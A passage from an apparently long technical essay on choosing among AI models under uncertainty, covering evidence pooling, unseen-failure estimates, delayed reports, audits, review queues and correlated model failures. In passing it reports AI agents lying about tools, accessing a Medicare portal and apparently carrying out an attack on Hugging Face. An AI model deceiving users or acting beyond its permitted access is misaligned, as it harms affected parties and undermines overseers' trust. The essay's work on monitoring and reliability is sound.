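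The nearest-neighbour router did no better than the single model because it usually drew on the wrong family when the request's own family was missing from the records. When the records included that family, about 95% or more of the request's neighbours came from it. Without it, about 80% came from a single other family, which was rarely the one that would have best predicted how the models would do. Most of a law question's neighbours, for example, may be history questions, even though the models' strengths on history are a poor guide to their strengths on law.

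Torti and colleagues improved the results in two ways. First, in their weighted-families method, the router estimates how much a request resembles each known family and weights the families' averages accordingly, so no single family dominates. Second, they measured similarity by running each request partway through a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and comparing the model's internal states instead of the requests' meanings. Neighbours chosen this way nearly always shared the request's answer format (multiple choice or free text). Format explained most of the improvement on RouterBench but little of it on SPROUT.

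These gains are smaller for an operator who mainly wants to avoid failures. When price had no weight, none of the routers beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks. Using internal states helped mostly by improving predictions of price on RouterBench, but mostly by improving predictions of quality on SPROUT. SPROUT is probably the fairer test, because the researchers chose which layer of the language model to use after exploring RouterBench. On SPROUT, the best method in the table beat the single model by only about 0.02.

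Other routers have done much worse than a single model. Wei and colleagues tested their router, which learns only from the results of the models it chooses (bandit feedback), on three tasks it had never seen. It averaged 66.1%, compared with 64.5% for the largest model alone and 52.5% and 44.6% for two routers that had learned from every model's results. The largest model still did best on two of the three tasks, so the new router's higher average came entirely from the third. *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) observes that most routers are still tied to the tasks and models they were trained on.

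### Borrowing from other kinds of task

An operator can treat each kind of task as part of a larger group instead of looking for the kinds most similar to it. A hierarchical model does this by estimating both the failure rate for each kind and how much the rates vary between kinds. The less they vary, the more the estimate for a kind with few results depends on results from the others.

Suppose a model's failure rates average 2% over many kinds of task, with about nine in ten of them between 0.4% and 4.7%. A distribution that fits this spread is equivalent to starting each new kind with 2 failures in 100 imaginary tasks. The estimate for a new kind is then

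(2 + failures) / (100 + tasks)

If the model failed 2 of 100 earlier tasks and then fails one of its first ten tasks of a new kind, the new tasks alone give an estimated failure rate of 10%. Pooling all the tasks gives 3/110, or 2.7%, which is far more plausible if the new kind resembles the old ones. If the first ten new tasks all go well, the pooled estimate is 1.8%, while the new tasks alone would give an implausible 0%.

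Suppose the new kind of task is a product recall, and the model actually fails on 30% of such tasks. After three failures in ten tasks, the pooled estimate is only 4.5%. It rises to 16% after 100 tasks and 27% after 1,000. If another model fails on 10% of recall tasks, an operator who relies on the pooled estimate will typically need about 40 tasks to see that the other model is better. By then, the operator will have had about eight more failures than if they had used the other model from the start. Those extra failures cost about $80 in total at $10 each, but about $800,000 at $100,000 each.

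If the earlier kinds of task had varied more, the model would have given them less weight. If they had counted as ten imaginary tasks instead of 100, three failures in ten real tasks would have given an estimate of 16% straight away. However, the operator can only measure how much the old kinds vary. The calculation assumes that new kinds come from the same population, but a recall may have little in common with anything in the record.

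Pooling can also hide a pattern that would help the operator. Suppose model B's severe failures all occur in one of 500 equally common kinds of task. B then fails severely on one in 400 tasks of that kind, for an expected loss of $250 per task, and never fails severely on the others. The best strategy is to use A for that kind and B for everything else, which costs about one cent per task overall, compared with ten cents for A alone.

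Two severe failures would be enough to suspect this, because the second would fall in the same kind as the first by chance only one time in 500. But two failures cost $200,000, and at a saving of nine cents a task, it takes 2.2 million tasks to earn that back. That would take an operator with 10,000 tasks a month about 18 years, so the discovery is worth making for that operator only if somebody else pays for it.

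### Judging one model by another

Evidence can also carry over between models, since many share training data and designs. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, from July 2026, describes a router called CABS that uses this carryover to reduce exploration.

1. A small neural network that has learned from old records predicts how well each model would do on the new request.
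2. The router picks a model, partly for its expected result and partly for what the result would reveal about others. It then sees that model's real score.
3. For some of the other models, favouring those it expects to differ most from the chosen one, the network predicts the difference in score. If the chosen model scored 0.9 and the network expects another to do 0.3 worse, that model gets a predicted score of 0.6.
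4. The router deducts each model's price, corrects for any consistent error in earlier predictions, and learns from the real and predicted results.

With K models, d features and predicted results for m other models per task, regret grows roughly like

√(dKT/(m+1)) + ε√(K²T/(m+1))

where ε is the size of the random errors in the predictions. With three predicted results for each real one, the first term halves. The second term is the penalty for learning from results that never happened.

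That penalty can be severe. One version of CABS mixes real and predicted results. On SPROUT, with a heavy weight on price, the neural form of this version scored 0.40, while NeuralUCB, an ordinary algorithm that learns only from real results, scored 0.55. A second version, CABS-D, trains a separate learner on real results alone and shifts weight to whichever learner is doing better. In theory, it does about as well as the better of the two. Its neural form scored 0.59 in the same test, and its simpler linear form scored 0.63.

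CABS-D beat the best competing online router by an average of 7.0%, 2.3% and 0.8% on three collections of recorded answers, with the smallest gain on SPROUT. When price had a light weight in the SPROUT score, linear CABS-D scored 0.77, while GPT-4o-mini alone would have scored about 0.76, judging by its average quality and price. Learning about all the models at once did little better there than always using one good, cheap model.

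The guarantee assumes that the errors in the predictions are a fixed bias for each model plus random noise. The researchers found that the actual errors also depended on the request. They acknowledge that the measure of similarity between models may get worse when the tasks change. When an operator has a new kind of task, the network's predictions might all be wrong in the same direction, and the router would treat them as evidence.

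Nguyen and colleagues use similarity between models in CUPID too, so that a person's verdict on one model changes the estimates for others like it. Routers can also take on models they have never used. *R2-Router* (2026) scored 0.623 on a combined measure of quality and price, compared with 0.590 for an earlier router, in a test that began with six models and added five new ones. In *PersonalizedRouter* (2025), a router that had learned from ten models and saw only a few examples from five new ones reached 86% of the performance of a fully trained version. Both results concern ordinary quality, and a new model could match similar models on that but fail in different ways.

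### Estimating what nobody has seen

Borrowing from similar tasks and models can't reveal a kind of failure that has never happened. The Good-Turing estimate at least indicates how common such failures are. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations:

chance that the next task shows an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / tasks reviewed

The share of tasks whose kind of failure appears exactly once in the record is a fair estimate of the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure. This is because each such failure would have been new to someone who had seen all the other tasks, and no other failure would have been.

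Suppose an operator has reviewed a million tasks and found 12 kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once. The chance that the next task fails in a way not yet seen is about 12 in a million. Over the next ten million tasks, the operator should expect about 120 failures of kinds that were absent from the first million. (Some of these will repeat one another, so there may be far fewer than 120 new kinds.) If each failure costs $100,000, together they add an average of $1.20 per task, which is twelve times model A's entire failure payoff. If each costs $10, they add about a hundredth of a cent per task.

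The number 12 is partly due to chance and could easily have been 8 or 16. It also depends on how reviewers sort failures, because a reviewer who treats every misread date as a separate kind will count far more kinds that appear only once. The estimate is useless for a model like B, whose ordinary failures are all of one familiar kind. Before the first severe failure, no kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, and the rule of three is a safer guide.

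*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought the method from ecology to software testing. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program millions of random inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme treated each path through the code as a species and fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, for a week.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
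| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 78% | 98% |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

The last estimate also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours it implied a total of about 6,400 paths, but after a week Böhme's estimate was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. The early estimate was nearly a fifth too high, though it correctly indicated that many paths remained to be found.

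The calculation assumes that the probabilities of the different kinds don't change much during the test. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by design, because they keep and vary the inputs that revealed something new. Böhme's first experiments suggested that this did little harm. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that the usual estimates were systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer.

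Deployed language models can have the same problem. When someone finds a wording that tricks a chatbot and posts it online, thousands of people may try it and variations on it the next day. A one-in-a-million failure then becomes common, even though the model hasn't changed.

The estimate can also be much too high if one test reveals many things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th run enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives a "probability" of more than 10. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives three runs and an estimate of 3%. In tests on real software, their method's median error was one fifth of the standard method's. An operator should likewise count a task once even if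 it went wrong in 15 new ways.

### When the evidence goes out of date

A large record of a model's results is less useful if the model is about to be replaced. OpenAI's GPT-5 series had four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every two months. At that pace, an operator with 10,000 tasks a month collects 20,000 results before the next release. Even if none is a severe failure, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is 1.5 in 10,000. If a severe failure costs $100,000, the expected loss could be as high as $15 a task.

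Providers may also change a model without announcing it, and the tasks change too. Learning algorithms usually handle this by dropping old results or giving them less weight. A sliding window uses only the most recent W results. Discounting keeps every result but multiplies its weight by a number slightly below 1 each time a new one arrives. With a multiplier of 0.999, a result counts for about half as much after 700 tasks, and a long record has the total weight of about 1,000 new results.

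Forgetting has a cost in data. A window of W results leaves an error from chance of about 1/√W. If the true failure rate drifts by v per task, old results add an error of up to about vW. These are equal when

W = v^(−2/3)

If the rate drifts by ten percentage points over a million tasks, v is 1 in 10 million. The best window is about 46,000 tasks, and each error is about half a percentage point. If the rate drifts that far in 10,000 tasks, the best window is about 2,200 tasks and each error is about two percentage points.

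Discarding old results is tolerable for ordinary failures but doesn't work for severe ones. An operator who sees no failures in a window of 2,200 tasks can't establish that the rate is below about 1 in 700, however many years the monitoring continues. ParetoBandit's standard memory holds the equivalent of about 333 requests, so its limit is about 1 in 110. One remedy is to use a short memory for ordinary failures and a long one for severe failures, keeping each severe case on record until someone shows that its cause is gone.

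When a new version replaces an old one, the operator can also count part of the old version's record as evidence about the new one. If each old task counts as a twentieth of a new one, 200,000 old tasks without a failure count as 10,000 new ones. The right fraction depends on how much the versions differ, and they can differ a lot, as the jump in GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools showed.

### Measuring how far evidence carries

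Operators can test the assumption on their own records. For each kind of task, they would hide the results, predict the failure payoff from kinds that arrived earlier, and compare the prediction with the hidden results. Using newer kinds to predict older ones would make the test easier than the problem operators actually face. They can test models the same way, by predicting each new version's failure payoff from earlier versions.

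The size of the prediction errors would show how much to rely on evidence from other tasks and models. The failure payoffs of models A and B differ by a factor of five, so predictions that are usually within a factor of two would be good enough to choose between them. If the errors are usually as large as a factor of ten, the operator should treat a new kind of task as unknown and give it to a person or the most trusted model until there is a record for that kind of task. Torti and colleagues ran a very similar test for quality and price, but a test of failure payoffs would also need the cost of each failure.

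One operator's record is too short to show whether severe failures cluster in certain kinds of task. A shared record could show this if it listed the model, version and kind of task for each severe failure. If 20 of B's severe failures were spread evenly over 500 kinds of task, nearly all would occur in different kinds, and operators could safely pool their results. If most occurred in two or three kinds, operators could use B for the others. At B's rate, 20 severe failures would occur in about 4 million tasks, which a thousand operators handling 10,000 tasks a month each would complete in 12 days.

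## Whether failures are reported in time and traced to their cause

A thousand operators could collect 20 of B's severe failures in 12 days only if each learned of a failure as soon as it happened. But a bank may take weeks to flag a wrong payment, and a customer who followed bad advice may never realise it was bad. When an accountant finds money missing at the end of the quarter, several models may have worked on the accounts, and it may be unclear which choice caused the loss.

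### Waiting for reports

Suppose a larger operator has 10,000 tasks a day, rather than 10,000 a month, and gives them all to model B. Suppose also that a severe failure takes 60 days to discover. In the first 60 days, B handles 600,000 tasks and makes about three severe failures before anyone could know of the first. On average, the first failure happens on day 20 and the operator learns of it on day 80, by which time B has made four and the operator has lost $400,000. If the operator had learned of the first failure immediately, it would have lost $100,000.

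Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out what delay costs a learning algorithm in general. If each model has a fixed average loss, then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + a constant × the largest number of outcomes still outstanding

In a stable setting, late failure reports are still accurate, so the delay only postpones the switch to a better model. Each outstanding task costs the operator at most the difference between the models. For A and B, that is 600,000 × $0.41, or $246,000, paid only once.

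If an opponent sets the losses, delay multiplies the regret instead. The algorithm that Joulani and colleagues propose for this case runs many copies of an ordinary method such as EXP3, and no copy takes a new task until the outcome of its last one arrives. With G outcomes outstanding it needs G + 1 copies, and each copy learns only from its own share of the tasks. If the regret of one copy grows like the square root of its tasks, the total is

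(G + 1) × √(T / (G + 1)) = √((G + 1) × T)

The delay is now under the square root, along with the number of tasks. Here is what a 60-day delay adds per task at 10,000 tasks a day, if losses range from 0 to 1 and we ignore constants.

| Tasks | Time | Fixed averages: at most | Opponent: about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 days | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 10 million | 2.7 years | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 100 million | 27 years | 0.006 | 0.08 |

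When an attacker changes methods every 60 days, each report describes a method the attacker has already dropped, which is why the last column falls so slowly.

The total delay also depends on the algorithm that assigns the tasks. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) proves that UCB1-style methods can incur the delay once per model, because they keep sending work to whichever model looks best until results arrive. Successive elimination shares the tasks equally and drops a model once it is clearly worse than another. With ten models and a 60-day delay, successive elimination waits about 60 days in total, while UCB1 could wait as long as 600.

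An operator can also limit how many tasks are awaiting outcomes. If B gets only 100 of the 10,000 daily tasks, 6,000 are awaiting outcomes at any time, and the expected loss from severe failures among them is $3,000. This is safer, but the operator learns almost nothing about B's severe failures, because the first is five and a half years away on average.

### Bad news that travels slowly

Missing reports do limited harm if they go missing at random. Lancewicki and colleagues show that if each report arrives with probability p, regardless of what it contains, regret is at most about 1/p times what it would be if every report arrived. Losing three reports in four therefore multiplies regret by at most about four.

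A reporting delay is much worse when its length depends on the outcome, because the reports that have arrived are then not a fair sample. Lancewicki and colleagues give the example of clinical trials, where some side effects take longer than others to appear.

Suppose model P fails on 5% of tasks and every failure shows up at once, say as a crashed program. Model Q fails on 10%, but four fifths of its failures are wrong figures that nobody notices for 60 days. Customers confirm successful tasks the same day. After Q's first 100 tasks, the operator has about 90 successes, two failures and eight tasks with no reported outcome. Q's observed failure rate is 2/92, or 2.2%, which is less than half of P's rate even though Q actually fails twice as often. Giving Q more tasks in those 60 days would make the operator more confident in this wrong estimate.

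The remedy that Lancewicki and colleagues propose is to widen each model's margin of error to allow for what the missing reports might contain. The added regret then depends on how long it takes for a share

1 − Δ/4

of all reports to arrive, where Δ is the smallest difference between the best model and another. When delay has nothing to do with the outcome, waiting for half of them is enough. For P and Q, Δ is 0.05, so the operator has to wait for 98.75%. For A and B, with losses scaled to a maximum of 1, Δ is about four millionths, and the operator has to wait for all but one report in a million. B's severe failures account for five reports in a million, so this amounts to waiting for most of them. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a delay cost of roughly this kind.

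Often there is no clear sign that a report is missing. If customers only write in to complain, a task without a complaint may have succeeded, or it may have failed without anyone noticing yet. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (2026) mentions earlier methods that handle such cases using the distribution of the delays or the time since each interaction.

If the operator knows that only a fifth of Q's failures surface immediately, for instance, they can multiply the observed failure rate of 2% by five to get the true rate of 10%. This is difficult for severe failures, because an operator can only learn how long such failures usually stay hidden after several have already happened.

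The delays can be long even for the companies that build the models. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI learned of it in August, one to three months later depending on the exact days. At 10,000 tasks a day, B would have about 1.6 to 4.6 severe failures in that time.

### Failures that nobody reports

The theory of partial monitoring covers learners who may never see their losses. In each round the learner acts, suffers a loss and receives a signal that may not reveal how large the loss was. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted such problems with two possible outcomes into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for any finite number of outcomes. The last column of the table below places AI deployments in these classes.

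| Class | Regret grows like | After a million tasks, ignoring constants | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One model is at least as good as the others whatever happens |
| Easy | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | Every failure produces a free report |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Only paid audits reveal failures |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | Nobody reports or audits |

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that in an easy problem the learner can get information from actions with small losses, while in a hard one it has to take an action with a large loss to get it. In a hopeless problem, according to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), at least two options could each be the best and no available signal distinguishes them.

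In the same deployment, an operator may easily learn about ordinary failures but have no way to learn about severe ones. If customers report B's $10 mistakes but nobody notices its $100,000 ones, B will always look better than A, and the operator will lose 41 cents a task without knowing it.

The classes describe only how regret grows with the number of tasks. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes that the known bounds for easy problems contain constants that can be arbitrarily large, so an operator may learn slowly even when the problem is "easy". Some strategies are still better than others in a "hopeless" problem, because an operator who can't learn which model is better can still avoid the one that could do more damage.

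### Paying to find out

Most operators can learn more by paying someone to check the work. In 2023, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, studied a learner that must pay a known price c each time it wants to see a result. They proved that its regret, including what it pays, must grow at least like

c^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The reason is that two models may differ by a small amount ε. Telling them apart takes about 1/ε² audits, which cost c/ε². If the learner chooses without telling them apart, it can lose about εT. When ε is (c/T)^(1/3), both amounts equal c^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so the learner loses about that much either way.

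Suppose an audit costs as much as the largest possible loss on one task, so that c is 1. Over a million tasks, the hardest difference to deal with is one percentage point. The operator can pay for 10,000 audits or risk losing a similar amount by guessing. If an audit costs a thousandth of the largest loss, it makes sense to audit every task. The total cost then falls to 1,000 times the largest loss, about the same as with free reports.

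One of the algorithms that Tucker and colleagues propose stops paying for audits once the models perform so similarly that choosing the worse one would lose less than further audits would cost. Another pays for a result only when the expected saving from better choices later exceeds the price. On records of which news articles Yahoo's visitors clicked, the second method earned about as much as a model that had learned from all the data for free. A simpler rule that audits a fixed number of tasks and then stops did poorly because it bought more results than it needed.

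Random audits are a poor way to find severe failures, however. Suppose the operator can discover B's severe failures only through audits, and audits one task in 100. B will then handle 20 million tasks on average before the operator finds a severe failure. By then, B will have failed severely about 100 times, at a cost of $10 million.

Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study routing among language models when the operator can afford to grade only m of T requests. At regular intervals, their algorithm looks back at earlier requests and picks the one whose grade would reduce its uncertainty most. With K models and d features, regret grows roughly like

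d × T × √(K/m)

so halving it takes four times as many grades. They tested the method on 60,000 requests from Nectar, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had judged, with six models to choose from. The table gives total regret.

| Requests graded | Grading only the chosen model's answer | Grading all six models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 74 |

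Grading all six models' answers to 1,000 requests takes 6,000 grades, yet it led to less than half the regret of grading 20,000 answers singly. An operator who can grade only a limited number of answers should therefore probably compare every model on a few requests, as long as producing the extra answers takes few resources and does no harm. Going back to earlier requests also helped when the operator graded only the chosen model's answers. With 20,000 grades, it reduced regret by a quarter compared with always grading the latest request.

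The method depends on storing old answers and on meaningful grades. It also looks for requests that are informative about average quality, which may not be the ones that lead to severe failures.

Operators can make some comparisons between people and models without a separate audit. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* that when a person handles a task, the operator can sometimes also see how the model would have done, just as an investor can look up how the stocks they didn't buy performed.

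### Overloaded reviewers

Audits can supply missing feedback, but they also take up people's time, and the feedback comes late when cases wait in a queue for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a human expert. The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only for questions it sends to the expert, and only after the expert has reached them in the queue.

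In the tests, the model wrote 20 answers to each question, and its confidence was the share that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and another 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The queue held up to eight questions, and the experts finished reviewing a question in 35% of rounds. The system wasn't given the model's accuracy at each level of confidence.

The KL-PBD algorithm starts with a low estimate of the model's accuracy and raises it as reviews come in. It therefore sends questions for review while the estimate is uncertain, but sends fewer when the queue is long. The table shows total regret over 100,000 questions with one of the models, Qwen3-4B. The first two datasets contain mathematics problems, and the third contains medical exam questions.

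| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Uses the average accuracy so far | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Takes the model's confidence at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Relying on the average so far failed because a few lucky answers could make the model look reliable at some level of confidence, and the system then stopped requesting the reviews that would have corrected that impression. In repeated runs of one test with a smaller model, the method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending largely on early luck.

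Using the model's confidence without adjusting it worked fairly well on mathematics, and on NuminaMath it beat the cautious version of KL-PBD. On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agreed.

KL-PBD's worst-case regret grows roughly like √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels. This is slower than the T^(2/3) growth that Tucker and colleagues proved unavoidable for paid audits, probably because a review here also replaces the model's answer with a correct one. When the choice between accepting and reviewing is close, a review costs little more than it saves, whereas an audit after the fact always incurs its full cost.

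The expert in this study can prevent a failure as well as reveal it, like the mentor who advises a learner before it acts. But Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, that the model's accuracy never changes, and that all wrong answers are equally harmful. An operator facing severe failures would at least need to weight each answer by the harm it would do if wrong, and tired reviewers with a long queue may start to miss failures.

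### Tracing a loss to a choice

A prompt report is still of limited use if it doesn't identify the choice that caused the loss. Suppose the operator sees only the total loss each day. On Monday model A handles 8,000 tasks and model B handles 2,000, and ordinary failures cost $820. On Tuesday A handles 2,000 and B handles 8,000, and the total is $280. Leaving chance aside, the operator can solve two equations and find that A loses ten cents a task and B one cent. If the tasks had been split evenly on both days, each total would have been $550, and the operator couldn't have told which model was worse, however many such days followed.

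When losses arrive late, one day's total includes losses from earlier days, which may come from a different model. The operator can give each model a long turn and ignore the losses that arrive just after a switch. If delays last up to 60 days and turns last 100 days, only the last 40 days of each turn count. Lancewicki and colleagues describe earlier work on learners that see only summed rewards. If each model's average reward is fixed and the expected delay is known, the guarantee is similar to the one for ordinary delay. If an opponent chooses the rewards, a delay of d tasks multiplies regret by about √d, so a delay of 100 tasks makes it about ten times larger.

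Failures in long agent runs are often reported late or hard to trace to their cause. An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions, and one run may involve hundreds of actions and several models. The operator may get a single result at the end, or a complaint months later from someone who doesn't know which run was responsible. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed an attack on July 16, 2026. OpenAI didn't find out until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

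If an operator can use either of two models for each of a run's 20 steps, there are about a million possible combinations. If the losses from the steps add up, the operator needs to estimate only 21 numbers, one for a standard combination and one for the effect of changing each step. The operator could eventually learn all 21 by choosing models at random. But these numbers aren't enough if a mistake at one step does harm only when another step also goes wrong.

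Theory gives limited help with runs of this kind, even when the report includes a full record. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) studies tasks with many steps in which an opponent can change the learner's losses. If the learner sees only the losses from its own actions, the paper's regret bound grows like (runs + total delay)^(2/3). With 10,000 runs and each report 100 runs late, the total delay is a million and the bound is about 10,000, ignoring constants. A learner that lost 1 on every run would lose the same amount, so the bound guarantees nothing.

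### Reports and audits that would settle the question

Operators can estimate how many failures go unreported by planting harmless errors, such as a wrong reference number on an internal invoice, and recording how many of these errors people report and how soon. If people have reported 240 of 300 planted errors after 60 days, about one such error in five takes longer to be reported or is never reported. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the share of real failures still unreported after 60 days is probably higher.

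A second check is to audit old tasks that drew no complaint. If 3,000 such audits find no failure, the rule of three puts the rate of silent failures below 1 in 1,000. At $10 a failure, the hidden loss is then less than one cent a task, which is good enough, but at $100,000 a failure it could still be close to $100 a task.

For severe failures, it makes more sense to check every task for the few outcomes that could cost that much. An operator could compare each payment with its invoice on the same day. If this costs five cents a task, the operator will spend about $10,000 before B's first severe failure and avoid about $300,000 in further losses compared with waiting 60 days for the news. Each record should also include the model's version and a run ID, so that anyone who finds a loss can trace it.

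If checks like these catch severe failures within a day, the decision to learn from deployment depends mainly on whether the operator can tolerate the first one. If planted errors go unreported for months, a record with no reported failures is weak evidence of reliability, and the operator has better reason to rely on tests before release or not to deploy. AI companies could help by publishing, for every incident, the dates when the agent acted, when somebody noticed, and when the company traced the action to its model. A few dozen such records would give other operators a first estimate of how long to wait before treating a lack of reports as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

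## Whether failures combine

An operator who heard of every failure on the day it happened and could trace each one to a single model would know how often each model fails. The operator still wouldn't know how often several models fail on the same task, or what happens when one model's output becomes another's input. Anyone who uses a second model as a check or a backup needs to know these things too.

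### Same records, different risks

Suppose models U, V and W answer yes-or-no questions, which come in four equally common kinds. Here are two possible patterns of errors.

| Kind of question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | U, V and W |
| 2 | U and V | U |
| 3 | U and W | V |
| 4 | V and W | W |

In both cases, each model is wrong half the time. Any two models are both wrong on one kind of task in four, the same share as for two independent models (½ × ½ = ¼). An operator who measured each model's failure rate and compared every pair of models would find no difference between the cases. But the joint-failure rate, the share of tasks on which every model fails, is 0 in the first case and ¼ in the second. For three fully independent models it would be ⅛.

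The best strategy also differs between the two cases. In the first, a perfect router would always find a right answer, but a majority vote would be wrong three times in four because two wrong models would outvote the right one. In the second, a majority vote is wrong only on the first kind of question, and no router can do better.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the general limit:

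accuracy ≤ 1 − joint-failure rate

It applies to any router or vote that returns one of the models' answers, because when all of them are wrong there is no right answer to return. Combining models can therefore raise accuracy above that of the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the joint-failure rate. This maximum gain is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. Chen also proves that no statistic calculated from pairs of models can determine the joint-failure rate of three or more models.

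For failure payoffs, this limit on accuracy implies a minimum expected loss. If all the models fail on the same one payment in every 100,000, and the least harmful of those failures costs $100,000, no router can bring the expected loss below $1 a payment. To reduce it further, the operator would have to abstain on those payments or find a way to produce an answer that none of the models gave.

### Programs written separately

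Suppose two models each fail severely once in 200,000 tasks, as model B does, and the operator pays an invoice only if both approve it. If the models fail independently, both will fail on the same invoice once in 40 billion, and severe losses almost disappear. If they always fail together, adding the second model doesn't reduce severe losses.

The first of these rates is too low to confirm by observation. By the rule of three, confirming it would take 120 billion tasks without a joint failure, or a million years at 10,000 tasks a month. Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written aircraft programs fail independently at very high reliability. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak.

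Engineers who used N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program and accepts the majority's output, had assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then received a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

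Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had described it inaccurately, and that it tested only whether versions fail independently. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether several versions are still better than one.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

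Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures when their programs voted. The average of 131 therefore comes entirely from the remaining third or so, which averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Voting did little on average in those groups, probably because two of the three programs shared a fault. An operator would have to test a group together to find out whether voting would remove its failures.

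Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Difficulty alone can produce joint failures, even if the programs have nothing else in common. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and never cause a failure, while on the other half each of two models fails 20% of the time. Each model's overall failure rate is 10%. Even if chance alone decides which of them fails on a hard task, both fail on ½ × 20% × 20% = 2% of tasks, twice the 1% that their separate rates suggest. For two models that find the same tasks equally hard,

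joint-failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across tasks

The variance can be much larger than the first term when failures are rare. If both models' severe failures all fall in the same one of 500 equally common kinds of task, the models will fail together once in 80 million tasks instead of once in 40 billion.

### Shared failures in model-written code

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured shared failures on a wider range of programs. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of faulty solutions to a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted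 input, this rose to 71.8%.

This comparison assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess comes from differences in difficulty rather than a shared way of thinking. The cause matters less to an operator, who has to deal with a joint failure either way.

A single solution passed every test 88% of the time. A majority vote of three solutions did so 90% of the time, and a vote of five 91%. These improvements are less than half of what they would have been if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

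The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. An operator would have had no reason here to choose a vote over the best single model.

Solutions that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 different patterns of failure, and Nogueira and colleagues traced most of them to the single mistake of considering a grid's size but not how its values were arranged. An operator who counted patterns would have overestimated how diverse these solutions were.

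### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Operators may also treat agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They found that, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-choice question would agree a third of the time.

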